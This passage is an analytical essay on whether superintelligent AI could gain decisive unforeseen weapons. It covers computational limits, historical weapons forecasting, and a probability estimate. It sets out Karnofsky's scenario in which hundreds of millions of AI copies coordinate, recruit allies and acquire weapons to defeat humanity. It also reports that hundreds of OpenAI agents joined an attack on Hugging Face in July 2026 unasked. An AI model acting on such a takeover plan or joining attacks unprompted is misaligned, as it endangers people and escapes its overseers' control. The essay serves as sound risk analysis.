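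On the limits set by physics and computation, Fearon cites *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), a RAND working paper by Edward Geist and Alvin Moon that proposes a preliminary framework for finding them. The work needed to solve some problems grows so fast with their size that more computing power hardly helps. If each extra decoy doubles the work of sorting real targets from false ones, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more decoys.

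Critics reply that such results have little bearing on real tasks. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a list of short arguments on LessWrong, points out that complexity theory mainly describes exact methods that must work on every case as problems grow without limit. Theorists believe no fast method can always solve the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Yet in 2006 researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points. An attacker also has only one case to solve, though a good but imperfect solution may not be enough for a disarming strike.

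An attacker can also go around a limit. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), an AI would be more likely to find unexpected ways to invalidate the assumptions behind a limit than to break the limit itself. For example, a password of 20 random characters has about 3 × 10³⁹ possible values, so a computer making a billion billion guesses a second would need tens of trillions of years to try them all. But if the administrator types the password into a fake login page, the attacker doesn't have to guess it.

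These replies are persuasive, so the limits give little reassurance that no such attack exists. They are more useful against specific claims. A strategist who says that AI will certainly locate every submarine, or predict every move of an enemy who chooses moves by tossing coins, is wrong, and greater intelligence would not make those claims true.

### How well people have foreseen weapons

In 1914, H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in his novel *The World Set Free*, 31 years before Hiroshima. He knew from the physics of his day that radium releases enormous energy very slowly, and he imagined releasing it faster. He got the details wrong, since his bombs went on exploding for weeks. Pimpale cites Wells as evidence that people can identify a dangerous technology before they know how to build it.

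Experts predicted atomic power less well than Wells did. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard, who had read Wells's novel the year before, was annoyed by a newspaper report of the speech and within weeks had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Rutherford was right that the methods he knew used far more energy than they released, but he wrongly assumed that nobody would find another.

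Wells's prediction is one success, chosen because it came true, and novelists have also imagined many weapons that never appeared. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory made a fairer test in a 2018 paper. They collected forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 and had experts use public information to rate how far each had come true. The forecasts were quite accurate overall, but those about gathering and processing information did significantly better than those about physical effects, such as new ways of moving or destroying things.

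The study is only partly reassuring, because it measured how many forecasts came true rather than how many important technologies the forecasters missed. Someone who correctly predicted better sensors would score well without mentioning cheap drones. The forecasts also covered only 20 to 30 years of research at its ordinary pace.

Yudkowsky once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", as Shariatmadari (2025) recalls in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*. Shariatmadari fairly adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right. The failed forecast is a reason for caution about predicting dates and about confidence in a single technology, and Yudkowsky's present argument names neither a date nor a technology.

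Pimpale expects the first decisive weapon to be one we already know about, for two reasons. Early superintelligence should reach the easier technologies first, and these are mostly ones that people would have developed anyway within 20 to 50 years. Also, an owner who could already dominate the world would not wait for something better while rivals caught up. This reasoning assumes that one of the known technologies works. If engineered pathogens, cyberweapons and the rest all fall short, the owner will keep looking, and the first weapon that works may be one that nobody listed. But rivals would also be making progress during that search.

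### Winning without a new invention

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder now called Coefficient Giving, thinks AI could defeat humanity without exotic inventions or superintelligence. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, published on Cold Takes, he assumes AI systems about as capable as people. Training such a system would take so much computing power that its developer could then use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. If the copies worked together against humanity, they could earn money, recruit human allies and acquire weapons until they had more workers and resources than their opponents.

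The weak point is the move from computers to the physical world. Several hundred million AI office workers could do a lot of research and hacking, but they could not guard a power station without robots or human helpers. Governments might also notice them and cut off the electricity they still depended on. Coordination between copies is now easier to believe, because hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone asking them to.

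If Karnofsky is right, humanity could lose to AI even if no technology is decisive on its own. The AI he describes would win as large states have usually won, with more workers, more money and more allies. Refuting the argument from unforeseeable weapons would therefore not show that humanity is safe from AI.

### What probability the argument supports

Lawfare's review of the book lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open, including whether a hostile AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Their argument does rule out a near-zero probability of success, because nobody can check weapons that have not been invented yet. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* draws only this conclusion, and includes technologies that nobody has concretely anticipated in a longer list of risks.

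To get a higher number, one has to estimate how far ahead the AI or its owner would be. Let *L* be the chance that everyone else ends up as far behind as the general of 1825, facing an opponent who has had time to build. Suppose an unforeseen weapon would then be decisive 80 percent of the time, and 10 percent of the time otherwise. The overall probability is

0.8 × *L* + 0.1 × (1 − *L*).

| Chance of an enormous lead (*L*) | Chance of a decisive unforeseen weapon |
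|---|---|
| 5 percent | 13.5 percent |
| 25 percent | 27.5 percent |
| 75 percent | 62.5 percent |

Both the 80 and the 10 are guesses. History offers a weak check on the 10. Of roughly a dozen major new weapons since the machine gun, none gave its first owner lasting control over a well-equipped rival. If one in ten such weapons were decisive, there would still be a 28 percent chance that none of twelve was, so the record is consistent with that rate but doesn't support a much higher one. Ten percent is probably too high for an owner whose rivals are only months behind and who still has to build everything in ordinary factories.

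Most of the disagreement about the final number is therefore about *L*, and the existence of undiscovered weapons does not help estimate it. Better evidence would come from measuring how much AI speeds up research, how quickly its owner can build what it designs, and how long discoveries stay secret.
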